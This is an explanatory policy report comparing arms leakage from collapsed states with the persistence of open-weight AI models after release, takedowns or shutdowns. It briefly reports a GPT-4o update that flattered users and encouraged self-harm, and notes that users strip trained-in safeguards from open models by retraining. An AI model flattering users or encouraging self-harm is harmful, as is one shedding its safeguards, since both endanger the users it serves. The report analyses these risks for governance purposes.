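# Whether released AI capabilities persist and spread when governing institutions weaken

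## Open release, state breakdown and three meanings of reversal

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus a small amount of code. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's answers. Open release means publishing a model's weights for anyone to download and run on their own machines. A model released this way is called an open-weight model.

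A government or company that regrets an ordinary product can stop its sale, repair it or seize it. Whether anyone could do the same with a published model depends partly on the technology and partly on institutions, including regulators, courts, hosting companies and the developer itself. There is a long record of states breaking down, weapons leaking from their stores and local workshops making more. AI has no such record yet, so the weapons cases are the nearest available evidence on whether a published model's capability would persist and proliferate when institutions fail. Persistence means that the capability remains usable over time, which takes more than a surviving copy. Proliferation is the spread of the capability to more holders.

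### Hosted access and downloaded copies

Most people use AI through hosted access, where the model runs on its operator's servers and users receive answers but not the weights. Because every request passes through those servers, the operator can identify users, limit how much they ask, watch for misuse and block them at any time, as Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond Release*.

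The launch of Claude Fable 5, a hosted model from the US company Anthropic, illustrates how far this control goes. Anthropic's launch notice, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards (training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks) that pass questions on some topics to a less capable model. These safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards lifted.

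Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide. Access began to return on 1 July. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic promised to search actively for security risks and deal with them, help write standards for later models, and tell the government about malicious use.

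In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) contrasts this episode with open release. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer switch the model off. Khawam argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

When a developer releases a model's weights, it first loses the ability to patch every copy. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI had no comparable way to roll back its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which was drawing more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face, a website where developers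 publish models. A developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) notes that the correction works only where users choose to adopt it, and a user who downloaded the model to do harm has the least reason to do so.

The developer also loses the ability to monitor use, because inference (running a trained model to get answers or actions) now happens on the user's own computer. A developer can ship filters with the weights, but Casper and colleagues call these trivial for a user to disable. Safeguards trained into the weights are harder to remove, but anyone can undo them with enough further training, so practical defences can at most make removal onerous.

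A developer can attempt the remaining kind of reversal, withdrawal, by taking down the download page or asking the hosting company to. This doesn't affect copies already on other people's disks, and users have put withdrawn models back online. Licence terms are a weak substitute. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports of Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, a use Meta's licence forbade.

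Tse and colleagues say that a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. This is somewhat more credible coming from them because one of the two organisations behind their framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models and so has a commercial reason to play the point down.

Most developers of open-weight models publish the weights but not the training data or training code, which is why specialists avoid calling such models "open source". Someone who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

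### What "irreversible" covers

The most authoritative statement on the matter is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report states that open-weight model releases "are irreversible" because nobody can recall the weights or roll back all existing copies. It acknowledges that takedowns by hosting platforms are a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, but motivated ones can still find a copy stored or hosted elsewhere.

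*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes releases as irreversible in the sense that users can copy, modify, host and redistribute a model beyond the developer's sight and influence. Claims that the capability will last forever, or that nothing can be done about its harm, need their own evidence. It helps to split "irreversible" into three questions.

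**Can anyone recall the copies?** Full recall means finding and destroying every copy, because a single surviving copy can replace all the rest. Partial recall means removing enough copies that most people who want the model cannot easily get it. Bengio and colleagues say full recall is impossible, but they concede in their remark about casual users that some partial recall happens.

**Does the capability decay if everyone leaves it alone?** A model file does not decay, but it cannot run by itself. Every weapon and every model depends on operating inputs, the things it needs to work, such as ammunition, batteries or codes for a weapon and chips and electricity for a model. Large models mainly need accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic that AI models use. Solaiman and colleagues say that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's large open-weight models, takes at least eight accelerators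 costing about $25,000 each, but they also mention much smaller models that run on a personal computer. A published model can therefore be available to everyone but usable by few, and how much the hardware limits its use depends on the model.

Skill can decay as well. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice or from one another and that written instructions do not fully convey, such as a technician's sense of why an experiment keeps failing. It is lost when the people who have it die, leave or stop practising. AI models complicate this because their weights may now contain some of that knowledge. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting relevant to biological risk, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports a score only 1.2 percentage points below that of the company's leading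 closed model. Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it, so the result is weak evidence of what a novice could achieve at the bench. It is still a reason not to assume that people with a downloaded model would lose know-how as people with a captured missile might.

**Can defence offset the harm?** In this case, copies of the model remain in circulation and still work, but they achieve less. For example, if software companies have fixed every flaw a model can find, its ability to find them is of little use to an attacker. Bengio and colleagues discuss such measures as societal resilience, and their examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling vaccines and keeping offline backups. They found little concrete evidence of how well these measures work against AI-related harm. They also warn that AI advances that help defenders can also help attackers, and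 cite one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity.

A capability can be reversed in one sense but not in another. A model may be impossible to recall and fully functional, yet nearly harmless because its known targets all have good defences. A very large model in a country without accelerators is unusable until somebody delivers the chips. Unlike recall and decay, offsetting is continuous work that somebody has to be there to do. DNA screening, for example, needs firms that screen and, probably, an authority that makes them, so the event that removes control over a capability may also remove the defence against it.

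### Four kinds of institutional weakening

Institutional weakening means a state, regulator, developer, hosting company or supply chain stops functioning. These failures affect weapons and models differently, and calling them all "collapse" hides most of the interesting differences.

State breakdown, the case with the most history, occurs when a government loses the ability to guard its stores, enforce its laws and police its territory, while trade in the rest of the world carries on. The standard example is Libya in 2011, where looters emptied the arsenals and traffickers took the weapons abroad. If a model is already open, the collapse of one country changes little about the number of copies, because that country never controlled them. It does change what people there can do with a copy without being policed. Accelerators and spare parts can still come in from outside, so there is no strong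 reason to expect the capability to decay, though local power cuts could interrupt its use. If secret weights escaped from a government's own computers, however, that would be leakage in the same sense as the looting of a depot, because the weights would have left the control of those meant to hold them.

A regulator can also lose its capacity or its will while everything around it works normally. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set safety standards and reporting requirements for developers of advanced AI, and President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, as Özcan and colleagues recount. Such a change weakens the checking of the next release and the enforcement of rules on the last one, but it leaves factories and servers running, so existing models do not decay. A government can also regain the will to act. Seventeen months later, the same administration shut down Fable 5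 with a letter. This was possible because the model was hosted. A similar letter would not have shut down the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people had downloaded in the meantime.

If a developer instead goes bankrupt, hosted access to its models ends when the servers stop, unless a buyer keeps them running, but downloaded copies still work. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that a government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on classified machines with no outside connection and no relationship with OpenAI. This independence is a selling point in ordinary times, but it also means that users keep the capability after the developer fails, without further patches from it. The failure of a company that hosts weights for download resembles a very large takedown, since new downloads become harder to find and existing copies are unaffected.

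The last kind is a failure of chip supply and electric power across much of the world. It has no precedent in the age of AI. An imaginary example is a war that stops production at the few factories making the most advanced chips, combined with long blackouts on several continents. In this case, decay could seriously affect models. Existing accelerators would work until they broke or lost power, and nobody could replace them. Tse and colleagues argue that the risk of misuse of the largest open-weight models already comes mainly from well-resourced actors, because of the computing power and expertise involved. A shortage would presumably narrow that group further. Small models on laptops would last longer, as would weights stored on disks, which could be run again if supply recovered. Many defences would be short of the same chips and electricity, and it is unclear whether attackers or defenders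 would suffer more.

### Why compare models with weapons, and where the comparison fails

Weapons provide observed cases of the same distinctions. When the Taliban took over Afghanistan in 2021, they acquired American helicopters and light attack aircraft, along with more than 650,000 small arms and light weapons. Chávez and Swed (2022), in *Weak States and Loose Arms*, judge that the Taliban probably couldn't maintain and fly the aircraft, and that the rifles mattered more, since even a new recruit can fire one. The Taliban possessed both, but their ability to use them depended on the skill and operating inputs each required. A model that needs a rack of accelerators seems to differ from one that runs on a laptop in much the same way.

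But a trafficker who sells a rifle no longer has it, whereas someone who passes on a model keeps a copy. Chávez and Swed report that the surge of trafficking after a collapse tends to be short, because even vast stockpiles run out and local fighters start keeping what is left for themselves, as happened in Libya by 2014. This is one of the more hopeful findings about weapons, but it does not carry over to models, because copying files does not use them up. Nor does anyone have to carry the files past a checkpoint, so the border controls and patrols that slow the arms trade have at best a loose equivalent.

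Harmful use is also much easier to see with weapons than with models. Chávez and Swed plotted the deadliness of conflicts from 2011 to 2017 against the smuggling routes out of Libya and found that violence clustered and intensified where the routes ended. Even that evidence is not conclusive about cause, since smugglers take guns to places where people already want to fight. Nobody can draw such a map for open-weight models, because a model on a private machine leaves no public trace of what it helped with. Tse and colleagues point out that developers cannot trace particular misuse back to its source. A lack of recorded harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety for models than for rifles, and Özcan and colleagues caution against treating the absence of catastrophic misuse so far as such evidence.

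## How weapons leave state stores and where they go

An army usually owns more guns than it has soldiers. *From Chaos to Coherence?*, a 2004 Small Arms Survey yearbook chapter, gives a rule of thumb of 2.25 firearms for each person in uniform. The guns that nobody is carrying are kept in depots by guards, presumably because the guards expect wages if they stay and punishment if guns go missing, and both expectations can end within a day when the state breaks down.

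### From the depot to the border

Weapons usually leave state stores after the guards do. The United States spent nearly $90 billion on Afghanistan's security forces. They still collapsed quickly without a lasting US military presence, according to the final report of SIGAR (2026), the US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction. Many soldiers surrendered or fled as the Taliban advanced in 2021, leaving their weapons and vehicles behind. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's army dissolved in April 2003. The American administrator, Paul Bremer, formally disbanded it in May, and the Small Arms Survey judges that this sped up the movement of weapons into private hands.

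Looting starts within hours or days of a government's collapse. Much of Syria had no security forces between 5 and 8 December 2024, as Bashar al-Assad's government fell. Hartley, Picard and CalibreObscura report in *‘Every Gun Was Taken’* (2025) that in the first 24 hours people tried to loot every government building they could find, including police stations and back offices. Army and militia commanders took weapons too, some for protection and some to sell. Chávez and Swed explain that ordinary citizens join in because the collapse that opens the depots also leaves people without police, so they want guns when guns are easiest to get.

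Much of a looted stockpile stays in the country. Iraq is the largest example. The Small Arms Survey estimates that the Iraqi armed forces and their trained reserves had at least 4.2 million firearms, but it calculated this from troop numbers and a rule of thumb for guns per person, so the figure could be far off. Coalition troops destroyed some of these guns, and most of the rest went to the Iraqi public. By early summer 2003, a few months after the collapse, foreign guns were reportedly coming in through Iran and Syria to meet the remaining demand.

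Where local buyers already have enough weapons, the surplus goes abroad. In an undergraduate thesis, *The Global Spread of the Real Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Danczuk (2015) explains this through incentives. Supplying weapons brings much the same profit and political advantage before and after a collapse, but the risk falls. A functioning government that arms a foreign rebel group risks sanctions, while a militia leader who has just taken over a depot has no international standing to lose, and the border may be unguarded. Chávez and Swed add that guns work as a kind of money in these conditions. People trade them for safety, basic goods or a way out of the country, and local leaders use them to win loyalty.

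The outflow then slows, sometimes within two or three years. Libya is the best-documented case of this.

### Why small arms travel further than heavy systems

Small arms are guns that one person can carry and fire, such as pistols and rifles. Light weapons, which include heavy machine guns, mortars and shoulder-fired missiles, usually need a light vehicle or a crew of two or three. Heavy systems are tanks, artillery and aircraft.

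A rifle is easy to fire, its ammunition and spare parts are cheap, and it keeps its value from one owner to the next. Chávez and Swed point out that a rifle is also easy to hide among other goods at a checkpoint, and that smugglers can spread a large consignment over many small trips, a practice known as the ant trade. The smuggler therefore loses little in a single seizure. A looted attack aircraft has very few possible buyers, and most looters either don't know them or wouldn't risk approaching them. The country that originally sold the aircraft probably also tracks it, whereas the monitoring of small arms is patchy.

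A source from Afghanistan's former government told the BBC that hundreds of armoured vehicles and Black Hawk helicopters were sitting unused in warehouses in Kandahar. American rifles from the same stock have turned up in several neighbouring countries.

The more training, maintenance and specialist help a weapon's new owner has to find, the less easily the weapon spreads. Advanced technology is not an obstacle in itself. The Javelin, a guided anti-tank missile, takes less than an hour to learn, and Chávez and Swed worry that weapons like it could leak out of Ukraine after the war. Some light weapons need little training, maintenance or specialist help, and in Libya's case they had larger effects than the rifles.

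### Libya after 2011

Muammar Qadhafi had placed arms depots all over Libya. Marsh, in *Brothers Came Back with Weapons* (2017), thinks he probably did this so that militias and the general population could fight on after an invasion. When the war began, the government controlled between 400,000 and 1,000,000 firearms, most of them Kalashnikov rifles, while few civilians owned a gun. Libya had only about 76,000 regular soldiers, so the government had roughly five to thirteen guns for each of them.

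The range is wide because nobody had a reliable inventory. IDA, an American defence research institute, reports the same problem with Libyan stockpiles in general, and quotes Libya's interior minister as saying in September 2012 that the supply "cannot be counted." According to Marsh, a much-repeated figure of 20 million small arms has no known method or source.

The war lasted from February to October 2011, and opposition forces took over depots in many parts of the country. Algeria reported its first seizure of Libyan weapons as early as April. Marsh concludes that the outflow was largest in 2012 and 2013, based on reports by UN investigators, fieldwork by research organisations, and press accounts of 75 arms caches seized by governments in the region.

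Mali is the clearest case of these weapons affecting a war. Hundreds of fighters from the Tuareg, a people who live across several Saharan countries, left Libya during and after the fighting and drove home to Mali with anti-tank weapons, mortars and heavy machine guns. They joined local separatists and started a rebellion in January 2012. Within three months the government had lost control of large parts of the north. The rebels' most useful new weapon was a heavy machine gun mounted on an all-terrain vehicle, which gave them speed and firepower.

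The fighters in Mali acquired their weapons in three waves, according to a 2014 analysis that Marsh cites:

- They began with small arms and light weapons from Libyan stockpiles.
- They then captured bases from the Malian army. Each captured depot made them stronger and helped them take the next one.
- After France intervened in January 2013, with up to 5,000 troops, it became harder to capture bases or bring convoys from Libya. The fighters raised money and bought weapons on illicit regional markets, where the sellers included Nigerians, Chadians and Libyans.

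French troops later seized tons of material in Mali, and most of what the fighters had been using came from the Malian army. Libyan weapons helped start the war but were not the main reason it continued.

Other destinations got weapons in proportion to what people there wanted and could pay. Buyers in Gaza paid high prices, and one Bedouin smuggler said Palestinian buyers had already paid for most of the weapons crossing Egypt. Armed groups in Egypt's Sinai bought from the same trade and used heavy machine guns against army convoys. Syrian rebels received ammunition by ship. Tunisia, which borders Libya, got relatively little, probably because fewer people there wanted weapons and the government tried to stop the traffic. Marsh found no sign of large flows across the Mediterranean into Europe, although smugglers were moving many people along that route.

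The arms traffic fell after 2013. UN investigators wrote in 2015 that transfers to Syria had declined over the previous one to two years, and a year later they found no information about recent ones. Shipments to Gaza slowed after Egypt increased its efforts to track and seize them.

Marsh offers two explanations. One is that other governments obstructed the smuggling. Egypt flooded smuggling tunnels under the Gaza border in February 2013, naval patrols watched the Mediterranean, and French troops intercepted convoys in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. In October 2014, French troops stopped six vehicles in northern Niger that were carrying several tonnes of weapons and ammunition to Mali. The other explanation is that fighting inside Libya intensified again in 2014, so Libyans wanted the weapons themselves.

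Prices are one way to test these explanations. In 2016 a Kalashnikov in Libya cost about $1,300 and a heavy machine gun about $5,900. Guns should have been cheaper if foreign patrols were the main thing keeping them in the country, because unsold weapons would have piled up. Smugglers were also trying to bring weapons into Libya. Greek authorities seized a shipment of 5,000 firearms in December 2015, and Spanish authorities seized 11,400 in October 2016. Before August 2014 foreign states had also legally supplied 65,000 assault rifles to the Libyan authorities. This evidence suggests that domestic demand was a large part of the reason weapons stayed in Libya. The patrols had some effect too, since they stopped convoys. Prices from a single year also can't show when the shortage began.

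Weapons are still leaving Libya. Hartley and colleagues describe the country as alternately a source and a destination for trafficked weapons, and say that Libyan weapons reached conflicts in Sudan, Chad and Niger in the two years before they wrote.

### Did the weapons cause the violence?

Chávez and Swed agree with Marsh that the flow of weapons out of Libya was slowing by 2014, partly because of demand inside the country. They disagree with him about how much harm the weapons had done by then.

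*Conflict contagion via weapons proliferation out of collapsed states* (Chávez and Swed, 2024) combines UN records of smuggling with a database of where violent events occurred. Its map of violence at the ends of the smuggling routes covers four main overland routes across 11 countries in the Sahara and the Sahel, and one air and sea route to the Middle East. The paper concludes that Libyan weapons were critical to the rise of violent groups in the region. Marsh regards the spread as a regional problem that states partly managed and that was less destabilising than people had feared.

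Chávez and Swed call the weapons an "exogenous" boost, meaning that the supply came from outside the conflicts it reached, and their causal argument depends heavily on this. Malian politics did not bring down Qadhafi, so when war broke out in Mali a few months after his fall, it is reasonable to suspect something that came out of Libya. But hundreds of fighters arrived with the weapons, many presumably with recent combat experience, and a map of smuggling routes and deaths cannot separate the effect of the weapons from that of the fighters or of conflicts that were already developing. In *Libyan Arms and Regional Instability*, Strazzari (2014) observed that loose weapons and new armed groups had appeared together on several fronts, but thought that the evidence about how groups got their weapons could not establish a strict causal relationship.

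Marsh asks, place by place, whether armed groups could already get the kinds of weapons that came from Libya. In Mali and Sinai these weapons had been rare or unavailable, so the Libyan supply gave fighters something new. In Gaza, Hamas already had the same types from Iran and Sudan, and in Syria the rebels were capturing army depots and receiving foreign donations. This approach comes closer to asking what would have happened without the Libyan weapons. Mali's history gives some support to Marsh's account. Danczuk recounts that Tuaregs had also rebelled in the early 1960s, the early 1990s and 2006, with out-of-date weapons and less success. But the returning fighters complicate this comparison too.

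Marsh's approach relies on what somebody seized, examined and reported, and the number of seizures depends on how hard the police are looking as well as on how many weapons are moving. Marsh thinks smugglers probably switched to smaller convoys after the French arrived. These are harder to detect, so some of the apparent decline could be due to better hiding. He also warns that press reports of seizures may be biased. Data on prices and imports inside Libya are useful partly because they point to a decline without depending on seizures.

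The two accounts conflict over Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group. Chávez and Swed call it a key consumer of Libyan weapons. According to Marsh, UN investigators could not verify media reports of this trafficking or examine weapons seized in north-eastern Nigeria. But there is clear evidence that Boko Haram captured very large stocks from the Nigerian army and police. Some Libyan weapons may well have reached the group, but Marsh's more cautious reading fits the present evidence better.

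Marsh quotes a 2016 field study by Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons found in war zones. The study concluded that illicit weapons in the Sahel had not come mainly from Libya. Mali's own crisis was an important source, as were badly guarded stockpiles in the Central African Republic and Côte d'Ivoire.

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Mali's army lost its depots partly because rebels with Libyan weapons defeated it, so collapse in one country can spread weapons twice, first from its own stores and then from those of a neighbour it has weakened. Chávez and Swed's map shows the resulting violence but not which army's rifles people were using. Marsh is right that local armies were often the larger source, but that is not very reassuring if the smaller supply from abroad led to the loss of their stores. Newspapers in 2013 were comparing Libya to a supermarket for the world's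 illegal arms trade. The outcome was mild by that standard, but Mali still lost control of much of its north.

### Albania, the Soviet Union, Afghanistan and Syria

Albania lost control of its state arsenals in 1997. The Small Arms Survey says this helped escalate the fighting in Kosovo and Macedonia, which both border Albania. It considers the episode only remotely similar to Iraq in 2003, where the lost arsenals were much larger.

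The Soviet collapse of 1991 released far more weapons. Chávez and Swed cite scholars who describe looters and traffickers selling hundreds of thousands of tons of small arms and light weapons, worth billions of dollars. Most of the destinations were in the former Soviet Union, including Chechnya, Georgia, Moldova and Tajikistan, but weapons also reached Romania, Turkey and Yugoslavia. Kaliningrad, a Russian territory cut off from the rest of the country, became an enormous illicit market. These figures are very rough, and a weight in tons is hard to compare with a number of rifles, but the geography resembles Libya's, with most of the known flow going to nearby places where people were fighting or about to fight.

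Afghanistan in 2021 differed from Libya because an organised force took over the stock largely intact. The United States left behind roughly $7.1 billion of equipment that it had given to the Afghan forces, according to SIGAR's final findings (Defense One, 2025). *Open Markets* (Blancafort, LeBrun and Varisco, 2025) uses a Pentagon document to report that the Pentagon supplied 427,015 small arms and light weapons between 2005 and 2021, and that about 316,000 of them were still in the country when the government fell. An earlier Small Arms Survey paper on the same document notes that the Pentagon had "low confidence" in one of its main sources and thought that actual stocks were lower. In February 2022 the Taliban claimed more than 300,000 light arms. Chávez and Swed give a larger figure of 650,000, but it rests on reports from 2017 and 2020, so it cannot be a count of what was in the depots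 in August 2021.

Sources disagree about how many weapons have leaked from Taliban control. Blancafort and colleagues worked with local researchers who visited informal arms markets in Afghanistan and the Pakistani borderlands between 2022 and 2024. They found no evidence of massive losses and describe the cross-border traffic as more of a "slow drip" than a flood. In 2025 the BBC published claims of much larger losses. A former Afghan official said that the Taliban had taken about a million weapons and pieces of equipment, and other unnamed sources said that the Taliban had privately admitted to a UN committee that at least half were "unaccounted" for. A Taliban spokesman denied any smuggling or loss.

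The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The BBC's figure of one million includes equipment other than weapons, and an item can be missing from the records without having left the country. According to Blancafort and colleagues, the Taliban inherited weak, paper-based records and then lost many of the staff who kept them, because nobody was paying their salaries. Many commanders regard the guns they captured as their own and resist registering them. A 2023 UN report cited by the BBC says commanders were allowed to keep 20% of the American weapons they seized. So half of the stock could be missing from the records while a much smaller share has left the country. Both accounts rely on sources that outsiders cannot easily check, but the market researchers at least describe their methods, so their findings on the size of the outflow deserve more weight than the claims of anonymous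 officials.

Some weapons have certainly left Afghanistan. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime's *Afghanistan’s unchecked arsenal under Taliban rule* describes separatists in Pakistan's Balochistan province and Baloch Islamists in Iran carrying NATO weapons, allegedly from Afghanistan. It also describes complaints from Tajikistan and Iran about smuggling across their borders. Investigators have documented material from Afghanistan as far away as Kashmir and Sinai. The most important recipient is probably the Pakistani Taliban, an armed group that fights Pakistan's government. UN monitors and a Washington Post investigation found that some American weapons had reached it, according to Dawn's *Equipment, weapons left behind by US in Afghanistan now form core* (2025).

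The Pakistani Taliban (TTP) obtained these weapons partly as gifts from an ally, the Afghan Taliban, rather than by looting. Mahmood's December 2026 article in a Pakistani newspaper, *UNSC report details Kabul-TTP nexus*, summarises a UN Security Council report that accuses the Afghan Taliban of giving the TTP financial, logistical and military help. The report puts the TTP's strength in Afghanistan at more than 7,000 fighters. Mahmood does not say how much of the military help consists of American weapons. The Afghan Taliban have kept many of the weapons themselves. SIGAR concluded that the captured equipment, weapons and facilities had become the core of the Taliban's security forces. In September 2026, CBS News reporters found Taliban patrols in Kabul still carrying American weapons and driving American armoured vehicles (*25 years after Sept. 11 attacks, Taliban rules Afghanistan again*,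 2026).

In Syria, Hartley and colleagues estimate that tens of thousands of small arms and light weapons passed to civilians, criminals and armed groups after December 2024. Some observers put the number that left state control in the hundreds of thousands. By 31 March 2025 there had been at least 121 reports of major seizures or surrenders inside Syria. Lebanese forces made 32 relevant seizures in just under four months after the Syrian government collapsed, up from 10 in the roughly four months before. Lebanon had also begun a tougher campaign to regain control of its territory, so smuggling grew by less than seizures did. But at least 20 of the seizures were on or near the Syrian border, and more than a dozen involved types of weapon specific to the Syrian army's stocks.

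Jordan also borders Syria, but its authorities reported seizing only a few firearms in the same period. Waters, an analyst whom Hartley and colleagues interviewed, attributes the difference to who ran the smuggling. Clans on the Lebanese border had long-standing networks that survived Assad's fall. On the Jordanian border, agents of the Syrian government had run much of the trade with little local support, so the collapse that released the weapons also broke up the smuggling route. Jordan's efforts against smuggling also helped. The contrast suggests that the size of the stock and the length of the border are not enough on their own to predict where weapons will go.

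### What weapon prices can show

Researchers can rarely count illegal weapons, but they can often find out their prices. A sudden fall in price suggests that more guns have come onto the market than local buyers want.

| Place and time | Weapon or item | Price in US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, month before the 2003 invasion | AK-47 rifle | 150–300 | Small Arms Survey |
| Baghdad, April–May 2003 | Automatic rifle | 25–150 | Small Arms Survey |
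| Iraq, about six months after Baghdad fell | Kalashnikov rifle | 200–300 | Small Arms Survey |
| Libya, 2016 | Kalashnikov rifle | 1,300 | Marsh |
| Eastern Afghanistan, late 2022 to mid-2024 | M4 rifle | 1,787, rising to 3,813 | Blancafort and colleagues |
| Eastern Afghanistan, late 2022 to mid-2024 | M16 rifle | 1,020, rising to 2,434 | Blancafort and colleagues |
| Eastern Afghanistan, late 2022 to mid-2024 | Night vision device | 2,575, falling to 781 | Blancafort and colleagues |
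| Syria, after December 2024 | Black-market weapons generally | Less than half the earlier price | Hartley and colleagues |

In Iraq the glut lasted only weeks. Rifles in Basra were briefly so plentiful that they were worth nothing, but prices then returned to roughly their prewar level. The Small Arms Survey gave two possible explanations for the strong demand afterwards. The collapse may have released fewer weapons than people assumed, or Iraqis may have felt so unsafe that they would buy almost any number. The price alone doesn't show which is right, because it depends on both supply and demand.

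The same difficulty affects the Afghan figures. Blancafort and colleagues describe the increases for the M4 and M16 as 13% and 38%, but the average prices they report more than doubled. Higher prices for American rifles could mean that the Taliban were letting fewer out, that more people wanted them, or both. Demand clearly matters in some places. Among the Afghan border provinces, prices were highest in Khost, where the Pakistani Taliban are very active. Replicas also distort the figures, because convincing local copies sold as American rifles lower the average price.

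Falling prices in Syria are similarly ambiguous. Looting had increased the supply, but many owners were also selling because the new authorities were cracking down on illegal guns. Prices are most convincing when they agree with another kind of evidence, as in Libya, where high prices coincided with large imports.

### A stock that can run down

The things that slowed the flow of weapons out of Libya all worked because a rifle can only be in one place at a time. French troops who seized a convoy reduced the number of weapons in circulation, and Libyans who expected more fighting kept or bought guns that might otherwise have gone abroad.

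Groups that hold looted weapons may be able to replenish them. Malian fighters took more from army bases and then bought others, and Libya imported weapons on a large scale. Blancafort and colleagues report concerns that the Taliban are trying to buy arms on international markets. But each of these refills takes weapons from another store or requires someone to make new ones.

None of this applies to model weights, because copying does not use them up. When police seize a disk, all the other copies remain. If a leaked or published model became less available over time, the cause would have to be different from the one that slowed the flow of guns from Libya.

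## How model weights are copied and what takedowns achieve

Anyone who shares an open-weight model keeps their own copy, so the number of copies grows each time it is shared. If ten people each had a copy and every holder shared it with somebody new each month, there would be 10,240 copies after ten months, whereas ten rifles passed on at the same rate would still be ten rifles.

Real sharing is much less regular. Most people who download a model probably never pass it on, but the few who do can undo a takedown.

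### How a model spreads from its first host

Developers usually publish a model on a large hosting site such as Hugging Face, where people download it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that the two most popular versions of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator, together had 5 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. The number of people with a copy must be lower than such figures suggest, because one person or server can download the same model many times and many people later delete it.

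Each download puts a copy in private storage, where neither the developer nor the host can see it. The same is true of leaked weights, such as those of Meta's first LLaMA language model in 2023. Leaked weights are as easy to copy as officially released ones.

Copies and altered versions of a model also come back into public view, and deleting the original's download page does not remove them. Another site may mirror the model by hosting or linking to a duplicate. Users may upload the original again, often because somebody has taken it down. They may also publish altered versions. Some of these are complete models, which contain nearly everything the original did. Others are adapters, small files that change what a model produces when a user loads the two together. Hawkins and colleagues counted more than 3,000 variants of another image generator, Flux, on Hugging Face alone. Casper and colleagues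 say that users have made thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) made the broadest count of mirroring, in *Monet*. They searched eight sites for image models openly advertised for a use that at least one major site restricts, such as sexual images or copyrighted characters. By the end of May 2026 they had found 23,947 models, counting each version and copy separately, and 40.76% of these were mirrored from another site.

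That percentage makes ordinary mirroring look more common than it is. One of the eight sites is an archive made up entirely of models from elsewhere, so all 8,318 of its entries count as mirrored. On the other seven sites, the paper's figures imply that only 1,442 of 15,629 entries, or about 9%, were labelled as mirrored. The real share is probably higher, because users also re-upload models without labelling them. Still, one archive accounts for most of the visible mirroring, which affects how easily someone could undo it.

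People can sometimes use these models without having their own copy. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 of them on two commercial services that run models for customers, and more than a third of those had come from the archive.

### WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM-2 and deleted it a few hours later. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, the researchers had accidentally skipped a required test for toxicity (offensive or harmful output). Several people had already downloaded the model, and they uploaded it again to Hugging Face and GitHub, a site for sharing code.

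A few downloaders were enough to defeat the recall, even though it is hard to think of better conditions for one. The developer itself wanted the model back, acted on the same day and gave nobody advance notice.

About a week after the release, 404 Media, a technology news site, concluded that nobody could remove the model from the internet. That prediction is reasonable, but a week is too short to show how long copies last. The episode is also weak evidence about whether hosts can make a model scarce. Microsoft had missed a test but hadn't announced any particular danger, so hosts had little reason to look for copies and users had little reason to worry about sharing them.

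### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Civitai, a site for sharing image models, had about 3 million registered users by November 2024. Many of its adapters made an image generator depict a particular real person, and people used them to make sexual images without that person's consent. Hawkins and colleagues identified almost 35,000 publicly downloadable models of real people, nearly all on Civitai, which had been downloaded close to 15 million times since November 2022. Of the 2,000 models they examined more closely, 96% depicted women.

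Civitai restricted content depicting real people in stages. In August 2024 it banned paid requests for such content. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) reports that these requests were still on the site at the time of writing, so the ban had little effect on existing requests. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai stopped users earning money from content depicting real people and made it harder to find (404 Media, *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). In May it banned models of real people altogether, and gave new regulations in the United States and Europe as part of the reason (404 Media, *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*).

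This time Civitai deleted models on a large scale. According to a 27 May update to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), all 35,000 models in the institute's study would be removed. By July, Civitai had deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. The higher number could be due to uploads during 2025 or a different way of identifying the models.

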